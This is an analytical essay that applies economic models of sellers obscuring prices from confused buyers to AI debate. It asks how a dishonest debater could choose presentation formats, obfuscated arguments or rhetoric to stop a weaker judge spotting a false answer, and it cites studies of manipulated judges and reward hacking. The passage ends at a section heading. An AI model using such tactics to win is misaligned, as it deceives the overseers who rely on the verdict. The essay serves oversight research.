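# Price-Format and Bounded-Rationality Contract Models Applied to the Judges of AI Debates

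## AI debate, its judge, and the economics of confused buyers

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Researchers proposed it as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for the supervisor to check directly. The verdict can be used to check a single answer or as a training reward, which teaches the systems to produce whatever wins. Both uses depend heavily on the judge, because a debater that can confuse the judge can win with a false answer.

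Economists have studied a similar situation in markets where sellers compete for a buyer who finds their offers hard to evaluate, and where the sellers decide how hard. Ran Spiegler built several of the main models of such markets, some of them with Michele Piccione and Kfir Eliaz. In these models the buyer, like the judge of a debate, must choose between rivals who know more than he does and want to be chosen. It is not obvious how far the similarity extends, or whether a debater can exploit a judge by the same means a seller uses on a buyer.

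### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and each aims only to win. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing."

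Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. By then the debaters have followed one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If each of them made the best available move at every step, where that path ends is evidence about the whole tree.

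The hope depends on a single claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter. If it holds, a debater does best to pick the true answer, since a competent opponent would expose a false one. In the original proposal, both debaters may even defend the same answer. In many experiments, the experimenter instead assigns the true answer to one debater and the false answer to the other.

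*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdict serves as the reward. Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique of it, and a weaker model, which does not change during training, votes eight times on whether Alice is right. Alice's reward r is her share of the votes and Bob's is 1 − r, so if she gets six of the eight votes, she receives 0.75 and he receives 0.25. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training they keep only Alice's first answer. Bob's role is to make the reward accurate, though he may lie in his critique. They use an AI judge because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a person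 could read in time.

### Two pictures of a limited judge

Bounded rationality is the economists' term for choice under limits of attention, memory or reasoning power. Spiegler's *Bounded Rationality and Industrial Organization* describes consumers whose preferences are inconsistent or shift with context, and consumers who lack the mental ability to compare complicated products. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare credit Herbert Simon with drawing attention to the limits of information processing in the 1950s, and they list three approaches in more recent work. The first posits a rule of thumb and works out its consequences. The second assumes that people optimise, but subtracts the effort of computing from what they gain. The third, which the slides describe as the most active in recent years, draws on psychology.

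Debate theory began with a model related to the computing-cost approach, in which the judge reasons correctly but only for a limited time. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can solve only the problems in the class P. If one AI system supplies an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If two debaters play perfectly, over a number of turns that may grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

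Their example of counting prime numbers shows the gain. Alice states how many primes are below a million and how many are below half a million, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too. Bob names a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty rounds a single number remains. The judge tests whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch a false total by only adding, subtracting and checking one number.

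Later theorists kept this kind of judge. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) represent human judgment as an oracle, a function that answers yes or no to any question and whose inner workings the protocol never examines. They count how many questions a debate needs to ask the oracle. For problems that break down into sub-claims in a stable enough way, they prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. They say that all earlier theory also treats human judgment as a black box. The best-known obstacle in this literature, the obfuscated argument, is also computational. It is a long argument for a false answer, with a flaw somewhere that neither debater can find with a reasonable amount of computation.

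Some versions let the oracle's answers vary from one query to the next. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which the judge handles this noise by asking many times and averaging the answers. Averaging works for random variation, but it doesn't correct a judge who consistently favours, say, the longer argument or the one with more technical vocabulary.

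This second judge, who uses rules of thumb, is the one that matters for the comparison with markets. He skims, compares what looks comparable and judges the whole from a part. More computing time would not necessarily help him. In the prime-counting debate he has all the arithmetic he needs, but the protocol still fails if at the last step he believes whichever debater sounds more certain. Holland and colleagues distinguish *what* a limited overseer can verify from *how* the overseer verifies it. They say theorists have mostly studied the first, but human overseers also have limits in the second, since the framing of even truthful evidence can change how they interpret it.

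Irving and colleagues raised this worry when they first proposed debate. They discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They argue that debate should work if the judge's ability is above some threshold, but leave open whether people are above it. A year later, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) still left biased and sub-optimal judges to future research. Experimental results so far are mixed. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical manipulation moved the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a finding more favourable to people than to AI judges.

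### Competition when the buyer compares perfectly

The economics starts from a buyer without this weakness. In the model named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, two sellers offer the same product at the same cost, each names a price, and the buyer takes the cheaper offer. Suppose the product costs nothing to make and the buyer will pay up to £1. If both sellers charge 60p, each makes the sale half the time and earns 30p on average. A seller who drops to 59p makes the sale every time and earns 59p. The rival then has a reason to charge 58p, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches zero. Two sellers are enough to eliminate all profit, provided that the buyer can always tell which price is lower.

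If both sellers charge zero, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only his own. A seller who raised his price would lose the sale and still earn nothing. Charging 60p each is not an equilibrium, because either seller could profit by cutting his price by a penny. *Price Competition under Limited Comparability* (Piccione and Spiegler, 2011) treats Bertrand's result as the limiting case of its model, in which the buyer can compare any two price formats. The counterpart in a debate would be a judge who always recognises the better argument. Such a judge would reject a false answer in favour of a true one, just as a buyer who can compare the prices rejects the more expensive offer.

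In some games no fixed choice is stable. For example, someone might hide a document in one of two rooms when an inspector has time to search only one. An inspector who searches the right room always finds the document if the room is small, but only half the time if it is large. If the hider always used the large room, the inspector would always search it, and the hider would do better to switch. Both therefore need a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each choice. If the inspector searches the small room one time in three and the large room two times in three, a document in the small room is found with probability 1/3, and one in the large room with probability 2/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/3. The hider can limit the inspector's chance of success to 1/3 by using the small room one time in three.

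The hiding game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Its value is the result each side can guarantee no matter what the other does, which here is a 1/3 chance of discovery. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices has such a value if the players can randomize their choices.

Debate is zero-sum by design and price competition is not, which affects anything one might carry over from markets to debates. (In the DeepMind version of debate, the two rewards add up to 1 rather than 0, but this does not change the equilibria.) If a confused buyer picks a seller at random, both sellers can charge the full £1 and earn 50p each on average, whereas perfect comparison would leave both with nothing. Debaters cannot both gain from a judge's confusion, because their rewards always add up to the same total. Confusion only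 moves reward from one debater to the other, and it harms whoever relies on the verdict.

### Three ways for a buyer to fail

*Choice Complexity and Market Competition* (Spiegler, 2016), a review of this literature, sorts models of obfuscation into two classes. In one, a seller chooses a framing device that affects how likely buyers are to compare offers correctly. In the other, each offer has many attributes, and the seller makes its offer strong on some and weak on others so that a rival offer is less likely to look better on every attribute. Contract theory describes a third kind of failure, in which the buyer understands the offer but not his own later behaviour.

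Framing means choosing a format, which is a way of presenting a price or an argument that does not change its true worth. For example, one bank may advertise savings interest of 1% a month and another 12.4% a year. The monthly rate is the better deal, since it compounds to about 12.7% a year, but a customer who cannot do the conversion cannot tell which to choose. In Piccione and Spiegler's model, a buyer who cannot compare two offers stays with his current seller. A judge may likewise face two arguments he cannot compare, perhaps a statistical estimate and a string of historical precedents. What does his verdict then rest on, and can the debater with the worse case gain by choosing a format that prevents comparison?

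*Competition over agents with boundedly rational expectations* (Spiegler, 2006) models a buyer whose mistakes come from sampling. Each offer has too many dimensions to grasp, so the buyer evaluates it from a sample. Suppose one account charges nothing for nine services and £50 for the tenth, while a rival charges £3 for each of the ten. For a customer who uses every service once, the first account costs £50 and the second £30. A customer who looks up one fee at random for each account, and takes it as typical, prefers the first account nine times in ten. A judge who reads a few steps of a long argument and trusts the rest is in much the same position, so a debater might be able to put the whole error into a step that the judge will probably not read.

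The third buyer mispredicts his own future choices. In *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) study people whose tastes change between signing a contract and acting under it, and who vary in how well they foresee the change. A firm that cannot tell these people apart offers a menu of contracts. Those who foresee the change fairly well choose a contract that binds them to what they want now. The more naive choose contracts that exploit their mistake, and the more naive they are, the more the firm earns. A free trial works this way when the customer plans to cancel before the fees begin and the company knows he won't. In a debate, the judge may accept a definition or a standard of proof in an early round, expecting to apply it a certain way later. Can a debater who predicts the judge better than the judge predicts himself use that early agreement to win?

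### An open question, and the nearest work

The UK AI Security Institute has listed the general form of these questions as an open problem in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the research agenda of the Alignment Project, a global fund of over £15 million. The institute notes that much alignment work models bounded rationality through computational constraints, and invites research on whether other formalisations would lead to different equilibria in the debate game.

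No published paper appears to apply the seller models to AI debate. The claims here about judges are derived by replacing the buyers in those models with judges.

*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) belongs to one of two closely related lines of work. It studies price complexity with AI systems as buyers rather than judges. The buyers can inspect every fee, and a contract leads to the same payment however it is represented. The experiment varies how hard the complete information is to process.

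The other is an economic model of a debate whose judge has no cognitive weakness. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), the judge announces a rule in advance that fixes each debater's chance of winning for every pair of arguments. The debaters then play a zero-sum game whose value is their chance of winning. In the running example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have gone with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 genuine historical cases to draw on and the other has 8, but each may present only four, so the politician cannot count them all. He can instead publish a random ranking of all possible sets of four and favour whoever presents the higher-ranked set. Thirty-two cases make 35,960 sets of four and eight cases make 70, so the economist with the weaker side holds the highest-ranked available set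 about one time in 500. The ranking is a pure surface feature, unrelated to wages, but it favours the truth because the judge chose it at random and committed to it beforehand. The buyers in the seller models also respond to surface features, but out of habits that they did not choose and that the sellers know.

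## How sellers use price formats to prevent comparison

Piccione and Spiegler start from Bertrand's market, where the product costs nothing to make and the buyer will pay up to £1. Their only change is that each of the two firms picks a format along with its price, and the two formats together determine how likely the buyer is to be able to compare the prices. Each firm chooses without seeing the other's choices and can write any price in any format.

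The buyer starts at one of the two firms, perhaps because he bought from it last time, and is equally likely to start at either. He switches only if he can compare the two prices and finds the other one lower. His confusion is fairly mild, because a price format can stop him from comparing the offers but can't make the more expensive one look cheaper.

Even so, the buyer's choices don't fit any consistent ranking of offers. Suppose he can convert dollars to euros and euros to yen, but not dollars to yen. He would leave a yen offer for a cheaper one in euros, then leave that for an even cheaper one in dollars. But if he starts with the yen offer and the dollar offer is the only alternative, he keeps the yen offer.

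### What each firm earns

π(x, y) is the probability that a buyer whose current firm uses format x can compare that firm's price with an offer in format y. The formats and these probabilities together form the comparability structure. The buyer can always compare two prices in the same format, so π(x, x) = 1. Most of the analysis also assumes that π(x, y) = π(y, x), which seems right for units of measurement, since converting pints to litres is about as hard as converting litres to pints. π(x, y) can also be read as the share of a large population of buyers who can make the comparison.

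Half the buyers start at each firm. The cheaper firm keeps its own half and takes a share π of the other half, which gives these profits for a firm that charges p:

| The firm's price is | Its profit |
|---|---|
| lower than its rival's | p(1 + π)/2 |
| higher than its rival's | p(1 − π)/2 |
| the same | p/2 |

If one firm charges 60p, the other charges 80p and no buyer can compare prices, they earn 30p and 40p respectively. If half the buyers can compare, the cheaper firm's profit rises to 45p and the more expensive firm's falls to 20p. So the cheaper firm wants buyers to compare prices, and the more expensive firm wants to prevent it.

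Piccione and Spiegler isolate this conflict in a hide-and-seek game. A hider and a seeker each pick a format, and the seeker finds the hider with probability π. The game is zero-sum, so it has a value, v*, which is the probability of comparison when both play as well as possible. Which role a firm wants depends on its price. It wants to seek at the lowest price that either firm ever charges and to hide at the highest. In between, it can't be sure which role it wants, because it doesn't know its rival's price.

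The same game shows how much profit a firm can secure in the worst case. A rival does the most damage by charging nothing and choosing formats as the seeker would. The firm then sells only to buyers who start with it and fail to compare. Its best response is to charge them the full £1 and choose formats that make comparison as unlikely as possible, so that its buyers find the better offer with probability v*. Its profit is (1 − v*)/2, the max-min profit. Piccione and Spiegler call a market "constrained competitive" when firms earn exactly this amount, because competition has removed all profit except the minimum guaranteed by buyers' limited ability to compare.

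### When one clear format is enough

Proposition 1 shows that in a symmetric equilibrium, where both firms follow the same strategy, both charge zero and earn no profit if and only if some format is certain to be comparable with every other format. One such format is enough, however confusing the others are, and nobody has to make the firms use it.

To see why, suppose that such a format exists but the firms still charge positive prices. Take the lowest price at which a firm uses some other format, and suppose the firm switches to the clear one at the same price. Against a cheaper rival, nothing changes, because the rival already uses a clear format and every buyer can compare. Against a more expensive rival, more buyers can now compare, and they all choose the firm that switched. The switch is profitable, so there can be no lowest price at which firms avoid the clear format. They therefore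 use it at every price, and undercutting drives prices down to zero.

Without a universally clear format, v* is below 1 and a firm can always make some profit by hiding. The firms also have to randomise, because no equilibrium has fixed prices. If both charge the same price, either can copy the other's format and undercut it, as in Bertrand's market. If one charges 50p and the other 60p, the cheaper firm can copy the other's format, raise its own price to just under 60p and still win every buyer.

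The simplest case has two formats that the buyer cannot compare at all, such as dollars and pounds for a buyer who doesn't know the exchange rate. If one firm tosses a coin to choose its currency, the chance of comparison is 1/2 whichever currency the other firm uses. So v* = 1/2, and the max-min profit is 1/4. In equilibrium each firm tosses the coin and separately draws a price between 1/3 and 1. The probability that its price is below p is

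F(p) = 1 − (1 − p)/(2p).

A firm earns the same profit at any of these prices, 25p per buyer in the market, so it has no reason to favour one. If it charges £1, it loses every comparison and keeps only the half of its own buyers who cannot compare, which is a quarter of the market. If it charges a third of a pound, it wins every comparison and sells to three quarters of the market. At 50p it is equally likely to be the cheaper firm or the more expensive one, and on average it sells to half the market. The two firms' profits add up to 50p per buyer, so a buyer pays 50p on average for a product that would cost him nothing if he knew the exchange rate.

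The buyer does worse when there are more currencies. If there are m currencies and he can't compare prices across them, each firm earns (m − 1)/(2m) and the lowest price is (m − 1)/(m + 1). With ten currencies, each firm earns 45p and the lowest price is about 82p.

### Cancelling the rival's choice of format

The coin toss makes the other firm's choice of currency irrelevant. Piccione and Spiegler call a structure weighted-regular when one firm can mix over formats in this way, so that the chance of comparison is the same whatever format its rival picks. Formally, there are weights β(y), summing to 1, for which the sum of β(y)π(x, y) over all formats y is the same for every x. They show that a mix has this property exactly when it is an optimal strategy for both the hider and the seeker, and that the constant is then v*.

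Their main result, Theorem 1, is that firms in a symmetric equilibrium earn the max-min profit if and only if the structure is weighted-regular.

Half of the proof is little more than adding up market shares, and *Competitive Framing* (Spiegler 2013) presents it compactly. By playing the neutral mix, a firm guarantees itself the market share it would have at its chosen price if the chance of comparison were fixed at v*. Its rival can do the same. The firms' actual shares add up to 1, and so do their guaranteed shares, so neither firm can get more than its guarantee. A firm that charges £1 therefore sells to a share (1 − v*)/2 of the market and earns the max-min profit. In a mixed equilibrium, every price a firm uses must earn the same profit, so the firm earns the max-min profit at all of them.

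The other half explains where extra profit comes from. Consider a firm that charges £1 and hides. Its profit depends on the mix of formats its rival uses across all prices. The firm would earn only the max-min profit if that mix were the best possible seeking strategy. But the rival seeks when its price is low and hides when its price is high, so its mix contains some of each. In a weighted-regular structure, the same mix is best for both hiding and seeking, so the hiding doesn't make the rival a worse seeker. In other structures it does, and fewer buyers discover that the £1 offer is expensive. Both firms then earn more than the max-min profit, without any agreement between them.

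Theorem 2 concerns how often the buyer can compare. The chance is the same at every combination of prices if and only if the structure is weighted-regular, and it then equals v*. In such a market a dear offer is as easy to compare as a cheap one. Prices follow the formula

F(p) = 1 − [(1 − v*)/(2v*)] × (1 − p)/p,

and run from (1 − v*)/(1 + v*) to 1. Hal Varian derived the same distribution in 1980 for a market in which a fixed fraction of buyers never compare prices. So when firms can cancel each other's choice of format, prices behave as if formats did not exist and some buyers simply did not look around.

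When the structure is not weighted-regular, a firm's choice of format must depend on its price. If a firm used the same mix of formats at all prices, that mix would have to be right both for hiding from comparison and for seeking it, and no such mix exists. Firms in a weighted-regular market may also tie format to price, for instance by using one of two interchangeable formats for low prices and the other for high prices, but they gain nothing by it. If the order of comparison matters, so that π(x, y) differs from π(y, x), weighted regularity still guarantees max-min profits, but firms sometimes earn only the max-min profit without it.

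In his 2013 paper, Spiegler extends weighted regularity to presentations that change how a price difference looks. In one example, each firm shows its price as a column in a chart and chooses where the vertical axis starts. An axis that starts high makes a small difference look large. If the two axes start at different points, the buyer notices the trick and imagines a chart that starts at zero, so either firm can make him use a zero axis. Suppose a buyer picks the cheaper firm only if the price difference exceeds some fraction of the visible axis, and this fraction varies evenly across buyers from 0 to 0.5. Both firms then start their axes at zero and charge 50p. Competition can therefore stop sellers from manipulating buyers and still leave buyers with a poor way to compare prices. In this example, a regulator who made both axes start at 20p would bring the price down to 40p.

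### Dear offers in obscure currencies

Weighted regularity does not measure how confused buyers are. It holds for two currencies that nobody can convert between, and it can fail when buyers are better informed. Piccione and Spiegler's star-shaped example illustrates this. A firm can quote its price in one major currency (the core of the star) or in any of four minor ones (the periphery). The buyer knows the exchange rate between the major currency and any given minor one with probability q, but never knows the rate between two minor currencies.

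If q is at most 1/4, the structure is weighted-regular. At q = 0.1, for example, the neutral mix uses the major currency with probability 1/7 and each of the four minor currencies with probability 3/14. An offer in any of the five currencies is then comparable with its rival about 23% of the time, and each firm earns about 0.386.

At q = 1/2, the major currency is easier to compare. Against a rival that spreads its offers evenly over the minor currencies, a firm that uses the major currency faces comparison half the time. If it uses a minor one, it faces comparison only when the two firms' currencies match, which happens a quarter of the time. A seeker therefore always uses the major currency and a hider always uses the minor ones, so v* = 1/2 and the max-min profit is 1/4.

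In equilibrium there is a cutoff price of 2/3. Offers between 0.40 and 0.67 are in the major currency, and offers between 0.67 and 1 are in the minor ones. A firm makes the first kind of offer one time in three. Now take a firm that charges £1 in a minor currency. A third of the time its rival uses the major currency, and the buyer can compare with probability 1/2. The other two thirds of the time its rival is also in a minor currency, and the buyer can compare only if it is the same one, with probability 1/4. The overall chance is

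1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3.

The firm keeps two thirds of its half of the market and earns 1/3. If its rival always used the major currency, the buyer could compare prices half the time and the firm would earn only 1/4. The firm earns more because the rival also charges high prices much of the time, and when it does, it too prefers that the buyer can't compare.

Piccione and Spiegler draw a more general lesson from cases where formats fall into two groups. If formats are easier to compare within a group than across groups, as with metric and imperial units, firms choose price and format independently and earn the max-min profit. If one group is easier to understand than the other, firms offer low prices in the simple formats and high prices in the difficult ones, and they earn more than the max-min profit.

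### How a clearer format can raise prices

If firms kept their offers fixed, making formats easier to compare could not hurt the buyer, since he would find the cheaper offer at least as often. But firms change their offers in response, so the result depends on which formats become easier to compare. Profits can rise only if the improved structure is not weighted-regular.

In a variant of the star, two central currencies replace the major currency. The buyer can still convert either one into any given minor currency with probability 1/2, but can convert one central currency into the other with probability 0.2. A regulator then merges the two central currencies and changes nothing else. By any ordinary standard, the market is now more transparent. Piccione and Spiegler's formulas give these equilibrium values.

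| | Two central currencies | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offers in a central currency | 71% | 33% |
| Price above which firms use minor currencies | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Chance that the buyer can compare a £1 offer with its rival | 43% | 33% |
| Chance of comparison over all offers | 53% | 44% |
| Profit of each firm | 0.286 | 0.333 |

The merger raises the average price the buyer pays from 57p to 67p. Before the merger, a firm at the cutoff price of 80p is indifferent between a central and a minor currency. Any rival in a central currency charges less, so the firm loses the customer whenever the buyer compares the two. The merger makes that comparison certain when both firms use central currencies, which gives the firm a reason to switch to a minor one. Its rival reasons the same way, so the two meet more often in minor currencies, where the buyer can rarely compare them and a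 high price is safer. The max-min profit stays at 1/4 because it depends only on how easily the buyer can convert between central and minor currencies.

Other reforms of the same star do reduce sellers' profit. If the regulator merges two of the four minor currencies and leaves the major one alone, profit falls from 0.333 to 0.3125. If more buyers learn the exchange rates between major and minor currencies, so that q rises from 0.5 to 0.6, profit falls to about 0.293. Both changes make expensive offers easier to spot, whereas the harmful merger only made cheap offers easier to compare with each other.

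Piccione and Spiegler also question a statistic that regulators use. They quote a 2009 European Commission paper, which was concerned that only 9% of consumers had switched their current account in two years and attributed this partly to the difficulty of comparing offers. In the model, the switching rate is half the chance of comparison, because a buyer who can compare is with the more expensive firm half the time. Switching and prices can rise together, although after the merger above switching falls as prices rise, as a regulator would expect. If the buyer's chance of converting between the two central currencies increases from 0.04 to 0.16, the overall chance of comparison rises from 51.6% to 53.1%, and each firm's profit rises from 0.259 to 0.280. A regulator watching the switching rate would wrongly conclude that the market had become more competitive.

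### If firms choose their formats first

Formats often last longer than prices. A bank can change its interest rate overnight but may keep the same fee structure for years. Piccione and Spiegler defend the assumption that sellers choose price and format simultaneously, arguing that many sellers, especially online, decide on both together. They also work out what happens when the choices are not simultaneous, and the results change considerably.

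Once both firms have committed to formats and seen each other's, each expects to earn (1 − π)/2, where π is now the chance that the buyer can compare those two formats. The firms' interests are no longer opposed, since both want π to be as low as possible. With two currencies that the buyer cannot convert, there is an equilibrium in which one firm prices in dollars, the other prices in pounds, and each charges the full £1. In the star, if every buyer knows every exchange rate with the major currency (q = 1), profits fall to zero when firms choose formats and prices simultaneously. But if they choose formats first, both can stay in the minor currencies and earn 3/8 each. A firm that moved to the major currency would only provoke a price war, because its rival would see the move before setting a price.

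A market experiment supports this reasoning. In *Choosing not to compete*, Crosetto and Gaudeul (2017) had students play three firms selling to computer-simulated buyers. Two of the firms could either adopt the third firm's format or keep their own. When firms could observe one another and many buyers were ready to compare prices, the firms kept their formats different and charged the highest prices in the experiment. Profits were lowest when the buyers were of the same kind but firms had no information about their rivals. Crosetto and Gaudeul conclude that the firms were cooperating, and that the threat of tough competition against any firm that became comparable sustained this cooperation. The experiment is not a clean test of the two-stage model, because repeated play matters as well as the order of moves.

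Timing may matter less in large markets. *The Equivalence Between Sequential and Simultaneous Firm Decisions* (Mamadehussene and Silva, 2020) studies shops that choose a price and whether to keep a product in stock. Suppose a quarter of buyers need the product at once. If there are two shops and they choose stock and price at the same time, both stock it. If they decide on stock first, only one does, because the other gains more from letting its rival raise prices than it loses in urgent sales. But if there are seven or more shops and each buyer considers only two at random, all the shops stock the product even when they decide on stock first, because each has little influence on the prices of rivals it seldom competes with. The result requires that firms cannot affect which rivals a buyer considers, and it does not apply when there are only two firms.

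Two firms may also want different amounts of confusion. *Firm prominence and price framing* (Chioveanu, Gu and Wenzel, 2026) has firms choose price formats before prices and drops the assumption that confused buyers divide equally. More of them go to the better-known firm. If half of all buyers are confused and they divide equally, each firm earns 0.25. If 80% of those confused buyers go to the better-known firm, it earns 0.40 and its rival earns 0.267. The rival also gains because the better-known firm has more captive customers and so less reason to cut its price.

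With the same 80% split, raising the share of confused buyers from 70% to 90% increases the better-known firm's profit from 0.56 to 0.72 but cuts the lesser-known firm's from 0.287 to 0.246, because the lesser-known firm relies on buyers who compare. If 70% of buyers are confused when the formats differ and 90% when both firms use the same complicated one, the lesser-known firm will therefore choose a simpler format than its rival. A standardisation rule that reduces confusion between different formats from 70% to 40% can undo this. Price competition with a simple format would then be too fierce for the lesser-known firm, so it adopts the complicated one too, and the share of confused buyers rises to 90%. Chioveanu and colleagues show that standardisation can backfire in this way only if the better-known firm attracts more than about 62% of the confused buyers. It may still achieve nothing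 if firms were already confusing buyers by other means.

### If the buyer learns, or treats the format as a clue

Piccione and Spiegler take the buyer's ability to compare as given, much as economists take his tastes as given. One objection is that people can learn an exchange rate if it is worth the effort. They reply that a person decides what to learn with many markets in mind, so his ability is more or less fixed within any one market. This is convincing for units of measurement, but less so for a mortgage, where an hour with a calculator might save thousands of pounds. They leave open whether buyers who chose what to learn would end up with a weighted-regular structure.

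The buyer's inertia has some support in experiments and fits the low switching rates that worry bank regulators. But in the model's equilibrium, he has a reason to abandon it. In the star with q = 1/2, every offer in a minor currency costs at least 67p and every offer in the major currency costs at most 67p. A buyer who had noticed this could switch from any firm quoting in a minor currency to one quoting in the major currency without knowing any exchange rates. If all buyers did so, expensive firms would lose customers by quoting in minor currencies, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. The modelled buyer never draws this inference. In a weighted-regular market where firms choose price and format independently, he can't infer anything about the price from the format, so his inertia is easier to defend there than in the markets where firms earn the most from it.

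Real buyers seem to react to formats. *Do Consumers Take Advantage of Common Pricing Standards* describes an experiment in which only some of the offers shared a pricing standard. Buyers were more likely to inspect the offers in the shared standard, which would give sellers a reason to adopt it. Crosetto and Gaudeul found in earlier work that people treated a product in an unusual format as if it were up to 15% more expensive on average. Both findings need at least three offers, because with two, neither can be the odd one out. A buyer with only two offers would have to learn from experience which formats tend to go with high prices. Crosetto and Gaudeul mention an experiment by Kalaycı in which human buyers appear to have learned a similar association, between complicated offers and high prices.

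### If the buyer can pay more than the product is worth

Piccione and Spiegler's buyer never pays more than £1, the product's worth to him, however confused he is. They argue that he can tell when a bill exceeds that amount, even if he cannot compare it with another bill, and can then walk away without paying. He also cannot overpay by switching, because he moves to a new firm only after comparing its price with his current one. A cooling-off period would also protect him from overpaying. The assumption is harder to accept when a product's full cost emerges slowly or the buyer never adds it up.

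Chioveanu and colleagues relax the assumption that no one overpays by letting firms charge confused buyers up to some higher limit. With a limit of £2, two equally well-known firms and 70% of buyers confused, both firms charge £2 and sell only to the confused buyers. Each firm earns 0.70, twice what it would earn if no one could overpay. The other 30% understand the prices and buy nothing. Confusion now creates waste as well as moving money from buyers to firms, because people who would have paid £1 for the product go without it.

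The case for regulation becomes stronger in such a market. Chioveanu and colleagues find that when confusion is this widespread, standardising or simplifying formats may still have no effect but can no longer make buyers worse off. Measures that make the two firms more equally well known can still backfire, because the lesser-known firm then has more confused buyers of its own and more to gain from confusing others.

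## When a judge cannot compare two arguments

A debater, like a seller, chooses both what to offer and how to present it. The debater offers an answer and a case for it, and a false answer corresponds to a high price. The seller model applies only where presentation can change the judge's verdict without changing the merit of the case. This condition is easy to check for a price quoted in two currencies, but harder to check for arguments.

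### What counts as a format

Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. Either can give the load in tonnes or kilonewtons (notation), discuss the whole bridge or each girder (level of abstraction), and divide the load by span or by axle (decomposition). Either can also rely on a calculation or on a record of heavy lorries that have crossed safely (type of evidence).

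A format is irrelevant to merit if both sides could restate their cases in another format without making either case stronger or weaker. The choice between tonnes and kilonewtons is irrelevant in this sense, and so is the choice between two ways of dividing the load if both account for all of it. Summarizing a case does matter if the omitted detail contains the mistake. The type of evidence usually matters too, because a calculation and a record of crossings support the claim to different degrees, and a judge who prefers one may be right. Using a computer-checked proof also matters, and it helps the judge because nobody can produce a valid one for a false claim.

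Piccione and Spiegler make the corresponding assumption about markets, that a firm can write any price in any format, and concede that this makes their model somewhat less general. For instance, if a format were a pair of prices for two parts of a product, it would fix the total price, so a firm could not use that format for a different total.

A change in notation alone can confuse an AI judge. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five openly available language models 3,600 arithmetic problems, each written in two or more exactly equivalent ways. Depending on the model, they solved 97% to more than 99% of the problems in standard form, but only 85% to 98% in every form tested. One model's accuracy fell from 98% to 70% when quantities were given in a smaller unit, such as 200 cm instead of 2 m. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found a similar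 drop with unfamiliar numerals. Telling the model which numerals correspond removed much of the drop, just as an exchange rate helps a buyer compare prices in two currencies.

### From sellers to debaters

| In the market | In the debate |
|---|---|
| Firm | Debater |
| Low or high price | True or false answer |
| Price format | Any presentation that leaves merit unchanged |
| Buyer can compare the prices | Judge can tell which case is better |
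| Buyer's current firm | Whatever the judge falls back on when he can't tell |
| Market share | Chance of winning |
| Profit (price × market share) | Chance of winning |

The analogy is weakest in the last row. A firm with a high price earns more on each sale, so it can afford to lose some buyers, but a debater gets the same reward whether it wins with a false answer or a true one.

A judge also has no current debater to stay with. The simplest substitute is to choose by coin toss, which has the same effect as assigning each buyer to a firm at random.

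### A true answer against a false one

With fixed roles, the experimenter assigns the true answer to one debater and the false answer to the other. Call them the honest and the dishonest debater, and suppose that they choose formats at the same time. If the judge can compare the two cases with probability π, the honest debater wins all of those debates and half of the rest:

π + (1 − π)/2 = (1 + π)/2.

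This is also the cheaper firm's market share. The honest debater wants a high π and the dishonest one wants a low π, so they are playing the hide-and-seek game. If both play optimally, the judge's accuracy is (1 + v*)/2.

| Formats available | v* | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At least one that the judge can compare with every other | 1 | 100% |
| Two that he cannot compare with each other | 1/2 | 75% |
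| Four, no two of which he can compare | 1/4 | 62.5% |
| Ten, no two of which he can compare | 1/10 | 55% |

These figures come from the model, not an experiment. They assume that the judge can always compare two cases in the same format, as in the market.

Weighted regularity determines whether firms earn more than their guaranteed minimum, but it has no effect on this result. It matters in the market because each firm sometimes hides from comparison and sometimes seeks it, whereas the honest debater always seeks it. With the formats of the star-shaped market at q = 1/2, the dishonest debater is therefore compared half the time, while a firm charging £1 is compared a third of the time. The judge is right in 75% of these debates.

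A debater can also state its case in more than one format. If there are four incomparable formats and room for two, an honest debater that picks two at random will include its opponent's format half the time, which raises accuracy from 62.5% with one format to 75%. With room for all four, accuracy is 100%. A word limit may therefore remove some of the honest side's advantage. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words in their training run because the critic otherwise won almost every debate by writing at length. They warn, however, that the limit can stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

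### Who speaks second

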